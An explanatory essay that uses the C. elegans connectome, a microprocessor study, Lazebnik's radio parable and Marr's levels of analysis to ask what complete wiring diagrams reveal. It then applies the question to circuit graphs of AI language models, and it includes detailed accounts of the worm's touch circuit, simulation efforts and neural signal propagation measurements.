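# Complete wiring diagrams without understanding: what a worm's connectome and a microprocessor suggest about circuit graphs of AI models

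## What is a complete wiring diagram, and what counts as understanding one?

A wiring diagram is a graph of a system's parts and the connections between them. The parts can be an animal's nerve cells, a computer chip's transistors or an AI model's units. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete diagram of the nervous system of a small roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but there is still no full explanation of the worm's behaviour. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip whose every transistor was on record, and did not discover how the chip computes. Researchers now draw comparable graphs for language models, the AI systems that produce text, hoping to learn from them how a model reaches its answers. How much the two older cases should dampen that hope depends on what the diagrams contain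 and what a person would have to be able to do to count as understanding one.

### The parts and their connections

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells or from the outside world, combines them as changes in the voltage across its membrane, and passes the result to other neurons, muscles or glands. Many of these signals cross a chemical synapse, where the sending neuron releases a chemical into a narrow gap and receptors on the receiving neuron respond to it. Whether the receiving neuron becomes more or less active depends on both the chemical and the receptors. Two neurons can also share a gap junction, a cluster of channels through which current flows directly between them, usually in both directions.

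A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in part of one, and the synaptic connections between them, including gap junctions (electrical synapses). It need not record how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. It also leaves out extrasynaptic signalling, in which molecules diffuse between neurons outside the synapses. To find out how one neuron affects another, experimenters stimulate the first and record from the second. The response they measure, which combines the effects of all the paths between the two cells, is called signal propagation.

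A transistor is an electronic switch with three terminals. In most digital chips, the voltage at one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate, a small circuit that outputs 0 or 1 according to a fixed rule about its inputs. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Several gates make a one-bit adder, which takes two binary digits and outputs their sum and a carry, and engineers build a processor from parts such as adders and storage registers. The chip's wiring diagram is its netlist, which lists every transistor and what each of its terminals connects to. Jonas and Kording point out that a transistor's output follows predictably from its input, whereas neurons are partly random and far more complex. Because transistors are predictable, anyone with the netlist and the transistor's rule can simulate the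 whole chip.

The AI models discussed here are artificial neural networks, which work by doing a very long sequence of arithmetic. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, most of them strengths of connections between units. Its activations are the numbers that the units take on for one particular input. Anyone with the model's file has all the weights and can record all the activations, so they have the complete raw diagram, but its parts are hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, describes how single units turned out to respond to several different kinds of thing. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that they take to represent one property of the input or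 the computation. A circuit is a set of features or model components, with their connections, that together carry out a task. A circuit graph draws a circuit as nodes and weighted arrows, and an attribution graph is a circuit graph for a single prompt. The graph that people hope to understand is therefore a redrawing of the wiring, based on parts that researchers first had to identify.

### Five abilities under one name

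Suppose several people each have a pocket calculator, and some also have its netlist. Each can do something that counts as understanding the calculator, but may lack abilities the others have.

| Ability | What the person does with the calculator | What the person may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Says in advance that 27 + 15 will give 42 | Anything about the inside of the case |
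| Simulating the system | Runs the netlist on another computer and gets 42 on a simulated display | How the machine adds, or even that it adds |
| Repairing or altering it at will | Mends a fault, or changes how the machine rounds | How the parts that need no attention work |
| Replacing a part with an equivalent | Takes out the adder and fits another that gives the same outputs for the same inputs | How the original adder worked inside |
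| Stating the algorithm briefly | Explains that the machine adds the digits from the right and carries | Which transistors do this, or how to mend them |

A clerk could do the simulation on paper. For every transistor, the clerk looks up the voltages at the terminals, applies the switching rule, writes down the new voltages and starts again. After an enormous number of steps, the voltages are those that would light the display segments forming "42". The simulation is exact, and the clerk has seen every event in it without needing to know any arithmetic. There is no more wiring data to collect. To understand the calculation, the clerk needs a description of what many transistors do together, short enough to keep in mind.

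Some repairs require more understanding than others. Anyone with a spare and a soldering iron can replace a scorched component in a calculator, but converting the calculator to count in twelves requires knowing every place where the design relies on ten. Diagnosis can require even less understanding than replacing a component. In Brown's (2014) parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, brain researchers scan 25 healthy computers and 25 with broken disk controllers. They find weaker links between processor and controller in the broken ones, and can then identify the same fault in other machines without knowing how a computer works. Jonas and Kording describe a stricter standard, which is to know a region's inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough that a synthetic component could replace it. They note that some engineers are pursuing this for sensory and memory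 systems in the brain.

For AI models, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. The person who predicts the calculator from school arithmetic doesn't meet this definition, because they use no knowledge of its mechanism. The definition doesn't obviously require an account that a human could follow. A huge program that forecast a model's outputs from its weights might well qualify, even though its owner would be in the same position as the clerk.

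A brief algorithm can fail to predict rare cases. "Add from the right and carry" doesn't cover sums too long for the display, so a person who relied on it would mispredict what the calculator does with them. Shorter accounts tend to leave out more of these cases, and in a safety setting the rare cases may be the ones that matter.

### Marr's levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known scheme for sorting these kinds of knowledge. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, he asked three questions about any machine that processes information: what problem does it solve and why that one, what algorithm does it use, and what physical form does it take? His example was a supermarket cash register, but the calculator works just as well.

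The answer to the first question is "addition", and Marr found the reason in the customs of shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The bill should not change if the goods reach the cashier in a different order or if the shopper pays for them in two piles. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. He held that these rules define addition. This is a slight overstatement, because addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, also follows them, but they do rule out multiplying the prices.

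At the level of the algorithm, the same sum can be done in different ways. According to Marr, pocket calculators usually work directly in decimal, whereas general-purpose computers convert to binary, calculate and convert back. A decimal machine adding 27 and 15 starts with 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and arrives at 42. A binary machine converts the numbers to 11011 and 01111, adds them to get 101010, and converts that back to 42, so the display looks the same. The third level, the physical one, allows even more variation. A child with a pencil may be following the same algorithm as a calculator's transistors, and Marr mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that two programmers built out of wooden toy parts.

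A netlist belongs to the third level, and it leaves out why a circuit is designed the way it is. For example, one common design for decimal calculators holds each decimal digit on four wires, so that 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. A plain binary adder turns these into 1100, which is twelve and not a decimal digit. The circuit then adds six, 0110, which gives 0010, the digit 2, with a carry for the next column. Someone tracing the wires could establish exactly when the circuit adds six and what that does to every voltage, but not why the number is six. It is six because four wires can carry sixteen patterns and decimal notation uses only ten of them, which is a fact about how people write numbers.

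Marr made the same argument about the eye. He wrote that wiring and interactions can explain how cells in the retina behave, but that understanding why each cell responds to a particular pattern of light requires some mathematics of image filtering. He compared studying only neurons to studying bird flight from feathers, without aerodynamics. He concluded that the level of the problem matters most and that an algorithm is easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the hardware it runs on.

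That advice has limits. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on clock-face addition. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. They knew exactly what the problem was from the start, which narrowed down the possible algorithms, but they still had to look inside the network to find out which one it used.

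The number of levels is partly a matter of taste. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four, with the choice of mechanism separate from the hardware. Decades later Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, added learning and evolution on top, arguing that someone who knows how to train a machine to recognise objects can reproduce the skill without knowing what algorithm the machine ends up with. He printed comments from two colleagues who doubted the additions. One thought that learning has the same three levels of its own, and the other that evolution might be just another learning algorithm. Whether or not learning counts as a separate level, Poggio's example describes present AI fairly well. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the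 mechanisms it produces.

### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, and it seemed to him that the more facts it gathered, the less anyone understood. He suspected that the field's method was at fault. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to try an approach on a problem with a known solution. This is the idea of a known-answer test, which applies a method to a system that is already understood to see whether the method reveals how the system works. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components and imagined biologists trying to repair it, knowing only that it is supposed to play music.

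The biologists first raise money to buy many identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and publish papers on the slight effects of repainting them. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot metal particles at the radios, and record which damage causes which defect. Neuroscientists call disabling a part a lesion, and AI researchers call it an ablation when they do it to a model. One lucky biologist finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire connects a long extendable metal object to the rest of the radio, and the object becomes known as the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then shows that the radio can work without this object but needs a certain piece of graphite. Eventually somebody discovers that apparently identical radios need one part or the other depending on the position of a switch.

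Lazebnik doesn't say so, but these are presumably two antennas for different wavebands. All the experimental results in the quarrel are correct, but nobody in the story has the concept of an antenna.

The biologists eventually catalogue every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. This is sometimes enough to repair the radio, as when one part is black and smells burnt but the same part in a working radio is red. But an old radio also has tunable components, and several may be set slightly wrong, which neither their appearance nor their connections would show. The catalogue is complete by its own standard but omits settings the radio needs to play music properly. A connectome without synapse strengths has a similar gap, but an AI model's file does not, because it includes the weights, which are the model's settings.

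An engineer could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributed the difference between engineers and biologists to language. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of the page with arrows going both ways to everything else. Engineers use standard symbols that they all read the same way, write down quantities such as a capacitor's capacitance, and can spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. Colleagues often objected that cells are too complex for this. He replied that a method which fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, and that complexity depends partly on who is looking, since the inside of his radio would overwhelm the average biologist but be easy for an engineer to understand. The essay is a satire and a thought experiment. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because its diagram was missing, and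 he granted that the essay may exaggerate the impotence of purely experimental work.

In Brown's retelling, an engineer who has traced the components and drawn the circuit diagram has thereby understood the radio and can reproduce it. That is fair for a radio, but the engineer had much of that understanding before starting to draw. Engineers already know what a capacitor does, what an amplifier looks like in a diagram, and that a radio is meant to pick out one broadcast and turn it into sound. A careful stranger who had never heard of broadcasting could build a working copy from the same diagram without knowing why the tuning circuit is there. A formal language does not supply this knowledge. The clerk with the calculator had a netlist, which is formal and exact, and still made no progress.

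Nobody designed the worm, and the people who train a language model do not choose its circuits, so no engineer can supply the knowledge missing from their wiring diagrams. A complete graph might be enough to understand such a system. It might instead be necessary but not sufficient, because what the parts do and what the whole is for must be learned some other way. Or it might be neither necessary nor sufficient, given that people can predict a calculator very well without having seen its wiring.

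## What has the worm's wiring diagram explained since 1986?

The worm's wiring diagram began as a tool for genetics. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, wanted to breed worms that behaved abnormally and find out what had changed in their nervous systems, so he needed to know the normal wiring. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), a history of the project, describes his search for an animal with convenient genetics, some interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to describe completely. Fruit flies seemed to have too many neurons and slime moulds had none, but *C. elegans* has about 300. It is also a millimetre long and completes its life cycle in three and a half days. Brenner expected the wiring to split one hard problem into two (how genes build a nervous system, and how the nervous system produces behaviour), but not to be enough by itself.

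### Fifteen years of tracing

Synapses are too small to see with a light microscope, so the group used electron microscopes, which work only on very thin slices of dead tissue. Nichol Thomson, the group's microscopist, cut worms crosswise into sections about 50 nanometres thick, which makes about 20,000 sections for a whole worm. In a photograph of one section, each nerve fibre is a small outline among many others. To follow a fibre, someone has to find its outline in each successive photograph.

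John White, a physics graduate who joined in 1969, tried to do the tracing with a room-sized computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, but it never did the job well enough. So he and Eileen Southgate, a technician who liked puzzles, did most of the tracing by hand on about 8,000 prints, numbering the outlines with fine coloured pens. When two numbered tracks turned out to be branches of one neuron, they rubbed out one set of numbers and wrote in the other. Then they followed each fibre again and listed its synapses. Every synapse should appear twice, once for each of the two cells it connects, so they rechecked any listed only once.

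White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* after 15 years of work. They sorted 302 neurons into 118 classes and counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions. Later accounts often round the total to 7,000 connections, but that figure counts individual contacts, and two connected neurons typically share several.

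The species has males and self-fertilising hermaphrodites, and the map is meant to show the nervous system of a typical hermaphrodite. The group pieced it together from overlapping runs of sections from several animals, so it doesn't exactly match any single worm. They had no hermaphrodite sections for one stretch towards the rear and used a male's instead.

The tracing was very accurate. Once biologists could make neurons fluoresce in living worms, they checked the paths of the fibres against the map and, according to Emmons, found only one error. Missing connections were a bigger problem. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009) returned to the original pictures and notebooks, rephotographed some of the old sections, and added or updated more than 3,000 contacts in a map with about 7,600. Most of the gaps were in the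 ventral cord, the main nerve along the belly, where the earlier map lacked details for 58 motor neurons (the neurons that drive muscles). Varshney and colleagues estimated that their own version was still only about 90% complete, partly because gap junctions are hard to recognise in the images.

Cook and colleagues published wiring maps of both sexes in 2019, redoing the hermaphrodite's so that they could compare the two. Scientific American's *Worm Wiring Diagram May Help Us Understand Our Own Nervous System* reports that the male has 385 neurons and that the sexes also differ in circuits with no direct role in reproduction. The new maps include an estimate of each connection's strength. In earlier work on the male tail, Emmons and his colleagues had based such estimates on the size of the contacts, because micrographs don't show strength directly.

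Wiring also varies between animals of the same sex. White and colleagues found one worm in which a motor neuron lacked the branch that normally carries all its contacts with muscle, and they thought such accidents might make individuals behave differently. Varshney and colleagues put the reproducibility of connections between animals at more than 75%, which still allows considerable individual variation. In 2021 Witvliet and colleagues added maps of several individuals at different stages of development.

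### From a touch to a muscle

A worm crawls backwards when touched lightly near its head and forwards when touched lightly near its tail. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985), Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues traced this reflex through six touch receptor cells, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. They worked out the connections from micrographs, then used a laser to kill the precursors of chosen cells and watched how the worms behaved without those cells.

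The table follows a touch near the head. The letters are arbitrary names for neurons.

| Step | What the micrographs showed | What other evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| The touch cells ALM and AVM respond to pressure | Fibres just under the skin containing unusually large microtubules (protein tubes), which made these cells candidates | Worms without the touch cells did not react to a stroke with an eyebrow hair; mutants with defective touch cells pointed to the genes involved |
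| The touch cells signal to the interneurons AVD, which signal to the interneurons AVA | The connections between these cells | Killing interneurons showed which ones the reflex depends on |
| AVD and AVA signal to the motor neurons VA and DA | Chemical synapses from both, and gap junctions from AVA | Young larvae without DA neurons could not crawl backwards; VA neurons have the same inputs and probably do the same job |
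| VA neurons contract muscles on the belly side, and DA neurons on the back | Junctions between each class and its muscles | Recordings from *Ascaris*, a much larger worm, showed that its matching neurons excite muscle |
| Muscles opposite the contraction relax, so the body bends | VD and DD neurons receive input on one side and contact muscle on the other | Recordings from *Ascaris* showed that its matching neurons inhibit muscle |

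The last two rows depend on recordings from *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm of pigs. Electron micrographs of *C. elegans* do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and its neurons were too small to record from at the time. *Ascaris* grows to 10 centimetres and has recognisably similar motor neurons, so researchers could test this with electrodes.

The laser experiments still needed the map. Chalfie said in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* that without it the group would not have known which cells were connected to which. The interneurons in the reflex come in left and right pairs, so killing just one cell may change very little. A search without the map might therefore have had to test pairs of cells, and 302 neurons make 45,451 possible pairs. With the map, Chalfie could predict which interneurons controlled backward movement and which controlled forward movement, then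 test the prediction on a few cells.

In one case, the wiring was a better guide to a cell's role than its appearance. The sixth touch receptor, PVM, looks much like AVM and, according to the review *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, responds to gentle touch. But White and colleagues noticed that its output goes mainly to a different neuron. The laser experiments were consistent with the wiring, since worms can escape from a touch without PVM.

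Genetics provided another kind of test. Worms with a faulty *unc-4* gene swim forwards normally but curl up when something touches their head. White found that the VA motor neurons of these worms have the usual shape but receive signals from the wrong interneurons, the ones for forward movement. David Miller, another former member of the laboratory, found that the gene makes a protein that regulates other genes, presumably including some that guide the wiring. Researchers had traced an abnormal behaviour to a change in the wiring, and that change to a gene, as Brenner had hoped.

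*Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* (2025) identifies another regulatory gene, *cfi-1*, which must be active in the PVC interneurons for worms to respond to a touch near the tail.

### Behaviours without an obvious circuit

The touch reflex was a favourable case because its purpose was obvious and its sensory cells had a distinctive structure. Most other behaviour depends on the nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibres around the throat that is the nearest thing the worm has to a brain. Emmons writes that the diagrams of this region showed a general flow from senses to muscles but no clear circuits. The neurons had so many cross-connections that almost any of them could be reached from any other in a few steps. Varshney and colleagues likewise found that a typical route from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron is only two or three synapses long.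 A researcher who finds a route from a smell receptor to a muscle therefore learns very little, since there are routes to that muscle from nearly everywhere.

Researchers also had to describe the behaviour better. A worm looking for food alternates between runs and turns rather than simply turning towards the smell and crawling. It turns less often when conditions improve and more often when they get worse, and nobody can predict exactly when it will turn. Someone searching the graph for a steering mechanism would therefore be looking for the wrong thing. Researchers first had to work out what problem the system solves, as Marr advised, a step that took no effort for the touch reflex.

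Laser experiments established that neurons called HSN are essential for egg-laying, and the map shows them contacting the egg-laying muscles. But HSN neurons receive hardly any synapses, so the map gives little idea of what activates them. White and colleagues suggested that these neurons might sense something directly, or that their main input might be chemicals that reach them from elsewhere in the body without a synapse, but they could not tell which from the micrographs.

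Researchers have nevertheless continued to get results from the map outside the touch circuit. According to Scientific American, they have combined it with genetics and recordings of neural activity to study mating, egg-laying, and responses to temperature and chemicals. X. Z. Shawn Xu's group used it to identify four neurons that respond to light, which nobody had expected the worm to sense. In 2012, Emmons and colleagues completed the wiring diagram of the male's tail and found functional sub-circuits for mating by analyzing the graph mathematically. Emmons took this as evidence that structure alone can be interpretable with the right analysis.

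*Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) divides the updated map into ten groups of neurons that correspond to broad categories of behaviour, and suggests functions for individual neuron classes. But Emmons wrote that the circuits behind behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are still unknown. His assessment carries some weight because he has spent decades making and defending these maps. The suggested functions are hypotheses, and the touch circuit shows that confirming one takes a lot of experimental work.

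### Simulating the worm

Nobody has managed to simulate the worm from its connectome the way one can simulate a chip from its netlist, despite decades of attempts.

Crawling was an obvious place to start, because the motor neurons along the body come in repeating classes with fairly clear roles. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of it in 1991. But a model of crawling needs some information that no connectome contains. White and colleagues passed on a suggestion that the long bare ends of some motor neurons sense stretching, so that a bend in one part of the body helps trigger a bend in the next. This signal would travel through the body itself, so it would not appear as a connection between neurons. Experiments by Wen and colleagues in 2012 supported the general idea, finding that motor neurons sense the body's posture themselves and use that information to drive the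 wave of bending.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2025) describes the attempts that followed. Teams in Oregon and Japan published more ambitious plans in the late 1990s, but neither was carried out. In 2004 researchers at Hiroshima University simulated the worm's motor control circuits, and their virtual worm responded to pokes on the head but did little else. The researchers knew which neurons connect but not the electrical properties of the cells and connections, so they used machine learning to find values that would make the virtual worm respond as a real one does.

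If researchers choose the values to produce the right response to a poke, then getting that response is no evidence that they have found the worm's own values, because quite different values might have produced it too. A better test would be whether the model predicts a behaviour that wasn't used in the fitting.

Other models have needed similar guesses. To calculate how activity might spread through the network, Varshney and colleagues made what they called a rough guess about which synapses excite and which inhibit, based on the genes active in each neuron. *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior* (2013) presents an ensemble of models of how worms steer along a chemical gradient. Using an ensemble is sensible when the wiring leaves so many values unknown, since a researcher can see which conclusions hold across all the models.

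The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an international volunteer project. It grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. Vella, Palyanov and colleagues (2013), in *Integration of predictive-corrective incompressible SPH and Hodgkin-Huxley based models*, describe how the project began joining electrical models of neurons and muscles, tuned to match experimental measurements, to a simulated body made of fluid-like particles. Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues (2015), in *The OpenWorm Project*, state a long-term goal of reproducing the normal worm's behaviour in a variety of environments. The project's other stated purpose was more modest, and arguably more useful in the short run. *OpenWorm*, its 2014 description, presents a framework in which biologists could build a family of models, each for a different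 scientific question.

OpenWorm has not reached the larger goal. In a 2025 Asterisk essay, a writer who is working on a simulation of the worm concluded that the project still existed but had made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, because the necessary data were not available. Newer models by other groups make fewer assumptions but still rely heavily on them. The writer believes that current microscopes can finally supply the data, but earlier optimism has proved wrong. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was planning to measure the neurons of living worms with light, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned his project in 2012.

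Partial simulations have been more useful. *Dissection of a sensorimotor circuit underlying pathogen aversion in C. elegans* (2022) combines a simulation based on the connectome with experiments on worms with particular neurons removed. In the simulation, stimulating one type of smell neuron together with the interneurons that command movement set off rhythmic activity in the motor neurons. Stimulating three other sensory types in place of the smell neurons did not produce this rhythm in the motor neurons for backward movement. The simulation only had to help researchers choose which neurons to test, so it did not need to be a faithful copy of the worm.

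### The argument over what the map was worth

By 2012 neuroscientists were arguing about whether to map much larger brains, and both sides cited the worm. That year Anthony Movshon of New York University debated Sebastian Seung, then at MIT and the best-known advocate of mapping the human brain's connections, at Columbia University. Movshon granted that people had built many elegant experiments on the worm's map, "but that connectome by itself has not explained anything". He said the map had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the worm and that there was still no comprehensive model of how its nervous system produces behaviour.

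Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, was at the debate and disagreed. She told Scientific American that researchers had learned much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours "through and with the connectome", and that her group consulted the wiring diagrams for every experiment. Xu thought nearly every study of the worm's nervous system and behaviour had benefited from it. Oliver Hobert of Columbia compared the connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not when or where they are driving. He still credited it with yielding many testable hypotheses and principles that apply well beyond the worm.

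Part of the disagreement was about money. Bargmann defended the worm's map but opposed a Manhattan Project for connectomes, because researchers were "not quite good enough at reading them". She thought sequencing the human genome was different because scientists already knew how to sequence DNA before they decided to do it on a large scale. So a researcher could consider the worm's map invaluable and still agree with Movshon that a human one was a poor use of limited funds.

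Florian Engert of Harvard, who was making an atlas of the zebrafish brain, had a more basic doubt. He said in Scientific American's *How to Map the Circuits That Define Us* (2017) that he tried to avoid the word "understand", and added, "If you map it out, you haven't really understood anything." His objection is about what counts as understanding, so the map could still be very useful. Olaf Sporns of Indiana University, by contrast, said of the 2019 maps that he could not imagine a complete account of brain and behaviour without such data. He said that working out how the elements connect was the only way to understand how a nervous system works.

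Engert and Sporns can both be right if a connectome is necessary but not sufficient, as many people in the field believe. The worm is good evidence that a connectome of this kind is not sufficient, since researchers have had one for four decades and still cannot derive most of the animal's behaviour from it. The evidence that it is necessary is mainly testimony from people who used it. Their testimony about the touch circuit is convincing, but no comparable group has studied the worm without a map, so it is hard to say how far other methods would have got.

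Movshon was right that there was no full account of how the worm's nervous system produces behaviour, and there still isn't one. His other claim, that the connectome by itself had explained nothing, is false if it means that the map contributed to no explanations. Researchers used it to explain why a worm backs away from a touch on the head and why an *unc-4* mutant curls up. The claim was nearly right if "by itself" means without any experiments on living worms, but White and colleagues, who made the map, had never said it could explain anything that way. They wrote in 1986 that the structure "does not in itself provide any answers" about how the nervous system develops or works, and offered it as a framework for asking more specific questions. They also thought it unlikely that the synapses they had drawn would match the working connections exactly, partly because some signalling seemed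 to happen outside synapses.

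## Why does the wiring alone not predict the worm's neural activity?

It took almost four decades to test thoroughly how well the synapses White and colleagues mapped match the working connections in a living worm, because researchers had to stimulate the worm's neurons one by one while recording from the others. But two neurons are enough to show why a wiring diagram leaves much about neural activity undetermined.

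### Two neurons and four outcomes

Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B, and B has one back onto A. Both synapses have strength 0.5, so each neuron passes on half of its activity. A also receives a steady input of 1 from outside. Both neurons respond linearly, adding up what they receive. Zero is a neuron's resting activity, and negative numbers mean activity below rest. The connectome does not record whether either synapse excites or inhibits.

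If both synapses excite, A starts at 1 and raises B to 0.5. B then adds 0.25 to A, so A rises to 1.25 and B to 0.625, and the increases shrink until A settles at 1.33 and B at 0.67. To find the end point for any combination of signs, let *s* be the sign of A's effect on B and *t* the sign of B's effect on A, each either +1 or −1. Then A = 1 + 0.5*t*B and B = 0.5*s*A, so B = 0.5*s* / (1 − 0.25*st*).

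| A's effect on B | B's effect on A | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excites | Excites | 1.33 | +0.67 |
| Inhibits | Inhibits | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| Excites | Inhibits | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Inhibits | Excites | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Every row has the same wiring, connection strengths and input, yet B can end up more or less active than at rest, and by different amounts. Each additional connection of unknown sign doubles the number of combinations, so 100 such connections allow about 10^30 combinations.

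Biologists can often guess a connection's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, from the genes active in the two neurons, but the guess can be wrong when one neuron sends the other both kinds of signal. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the neuron AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate. AFD nevertheless excites AIY, because it also releases neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that many neurons use as signals.

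A synapse's strength matters as much as its sign. If both synapses excite with strength 0.9 instead of 0.5, B settles at about 4.7, seven times as high as before, and at strength 1 or more the activity grows without limit. Anatomists can count synapses and measure their size, but Kyllmann and Keesey warn in *Connectomes* (2026), a review mainly about the fruit fly, that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights.

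The example also makes assumptions about the neurons. A real neuron may not respond to weak inputs, and its response may stop increasing once the input is strong enough. Timing can also change the outcome. If A excites B and B inhibits A, both strongly and after a delay, their activity may oscillate indefinitely instead of settling. The animal's internal state can alter how excitable a neuron is or how strong a synapse is, an effect physiologists know well from the circuit that controls the crab's stomach. A might also influence a third neuron through extrasynaptic signalling alone.

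Neuroscientists knew about these gaps long before they could measure them in the worm. Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, asked what researchers need beyond connectivity diagrams, and stressed the dynamics of neurons, the chemicals that modulate them, and parallel circuits. But nobody knew how far off a prediction from the worm's wiring would be.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

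Early evidence came from recordings of worms' spontaneous activity. In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and colleagues published a colour-coded map of cell types in the worm's brain, which let researchers identify individual neurons in whole-brain recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, such recordings showed no correlation with the connectome. Yemini said the finding was very controversial and that some colleagues could not believe it. An independent team replicated it the following year.

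Spontaneous activity is a weak test of a wiring diagram, however. Two neurons may become active together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and recording a neuron that stays quiet gives no information about its connections. Randi and colleagues at Princeton University therefore used light to activate neurons directly. They bred worms in which every neuron contained a light-sensitive protein system that could activate the cell, and a protein that fluoresces more brightly as the cell's calcium level rises, a sign of neural activity. Coloured markers identified the cells.

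The group immobilised 113 awake worms and recorded from each for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron, usually chosen at random, for up to half a second. They kept the pulses weak enough that the responses were about as large as natural responses to odours. Then they averaged each of the other neurons' responses over the following 30 seconds. They measured signal propagation in 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

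They counted 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, as functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by any route. They set the threshold so that only about 5% of the 1,310 should be false positives. They used a separate test to identify pairs that were reliably not connected in this sense. Many pairs passed neither test, often because the second neuron responded on some trials but not others, so the 6% is a lower bound.

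The results partly agreed with the wiring. Two neurons with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to be functionally connected than two neurons without one, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between them got longer. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were reliably non-connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron had no detectable effect on the other.

Comparing single synapses with measured responses is an incomplete test of the connectome, since signals can also take indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took connection strengths from synapse counts, inferred signs from gene expression, treating ambiguous ones as excitatory, and used common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with those of real worms. The two agreed poorly, with an R² below 0.

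R² compares predictions with guessing the average measured response every time. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' total squared error to the total squared error of the average guess. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the average guess score 0. A negative R² means that the predictions from the wiring had larger errors overall than always guessing the average.

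Randi and colleagues allowed one adjustment, a scaling factor to convert simulated volts into measured fluorescence. But a predicted response of zero stayed zero after scaling. Suppose three pairs of neurons have predicted responses of 0, 0 and 1 and measured responses of 3, 2 and 1. The best scaling factor is 1, which gives squared errors of 9, 4 and 0, adding up to 13. Guessing the average measured response, 2, for every pair gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, adding up to 2. R² is then 1 − 13/2, or −5.5. The real data contained pairs like the first two, in which a neuron responded strongly although the simulation predicted almost nothing.

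Despite the negative R², the pairs for which the simulation predicted large responses tended to have larger measured ones. The wiring therefore gave the simulation some information about which neurons affect which, but the simulation predicted the sizes of those effects poorly.

To check whether they had guessed the connection strengths and signs badly, the group fitted both to the measured responses, allowing only connections in the connectome. The agreement improved but remained poor.

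They also tested which description best predicted spontaneous activity, using separate recordings from worms without the light-sensitive proteins. Raw synapse counts predicted it poorly, the simulation somewhat better, and the measured responses best. The measured responses did especially well when the researchers drove activity from only six neurons. That result is somewhat inflated because the group had selected the six for how well they matched the recordings, but the measured responses also predicted activity better than the anatomy did when all the neurons drove it.

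The experiment has limitations that could exaggerate the mismatch. The modified worms were unhealthy and crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed, so signals may travel differently in ordinary worms. The researchers stimulated one neuron at a time, so the experiment can't show what happens when several are active together. And if the simulation's assumptions about timing or other properties were wrong, the resulting errors would be blamed on the wiring. But the simulation doesn't affect the finding that some directly wired pairs had no detectable response, or the evidence that some signals bypass the synapses.

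### Signals that bypass the synapses

Neurons package neuropeptides and some other messengers in dense-core vesicles, small containers that can release their contents away from a synapse. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* lack a protein needed for this release. Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 18 of these mutants and found proportionally fewer functional connections. The mutants' responses also matched the predictions from anatomy better than ordinary worms' responses did, though the match was still poor. This is consistent with extrasynaptic signalling causing part of the mismatch but not all of it.

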